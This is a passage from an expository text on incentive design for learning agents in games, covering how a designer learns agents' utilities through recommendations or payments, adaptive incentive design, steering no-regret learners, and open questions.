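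The designer does not learn the amounts 0.3 and 0.6, because doubling all of an agent's utilities would not change any of its responses. A designer who wants the largest total value must compare one agent's gain with another's loss, and payments supply the common unit needed to do so.

The number of recommendation schemes needed grows as mnM log(1/ε), where m is the largest number of actions any agent has. This grows much more slowly with accuracy than the 1/ε² rounds needed for payments, because these agents respond to each recommendation at once, without memory. The result assumes that no action is always at least as good as another, which excludes the noisy neighbours. Agents who always choose their single best action reveal less, because the designer never sees how their other actions compare. Alanqary and colleagues construct two different games, with four actions for one agent, in which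 the best choices are always the same.

Knowing the form of the utilities makes learning easier, as it did for the users with logarithmic utilities on the shared link. Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, assume that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of known functions, with unknown weights. The designer announces incentives, observes the agents' choices and adjusts the estimated weights to better predict those choices. The designer then announces the incentives that would produce the target if the estimates were right.

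If the observations vary enough to tell the weights apart, the estimation error shrinks exponentially. The proofs assume that agents either reach a Nash equilibrium in each round or follow an update rule whose form the designer knows. Canyakmaz and colleagues (2024) also steer agents by changing their rewards, and Yorulmaz and Başar place this work among designs that model specific learning rules. A designer who assumes only that agents are no-regret learners loses this exponential rate but gets a guarantee that covers many ways of learning.

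Instead of paying agents, a designer might join the game and influence them through its own actions. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) examines when a single player can steer agents who follow a standard family of no-regret rules. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that without payments, a player generally cannot learn the others' utilities unless it knows how they learn or the game meets extra conditions.

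### What remains open

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ask whether a designer can steer agents without learning all their utilities. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion combinations of actions, so learning the utilities for every combination is impractical. The bonus and promise for a simple game use none of these utilities. A designer who guesses that a good outcome is an equilibrium can offer them and see whether small payments are enough for agents to settle there. Searching for the best outcome this way could still take a very long time, because the designer may have to test every combination.

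They also leave open whether payments alone, without signals, can reveal the utilities of several agents. Yorulmaz and Başar list the related problem of replacing the assumption of no regret within each context with a more standard one.
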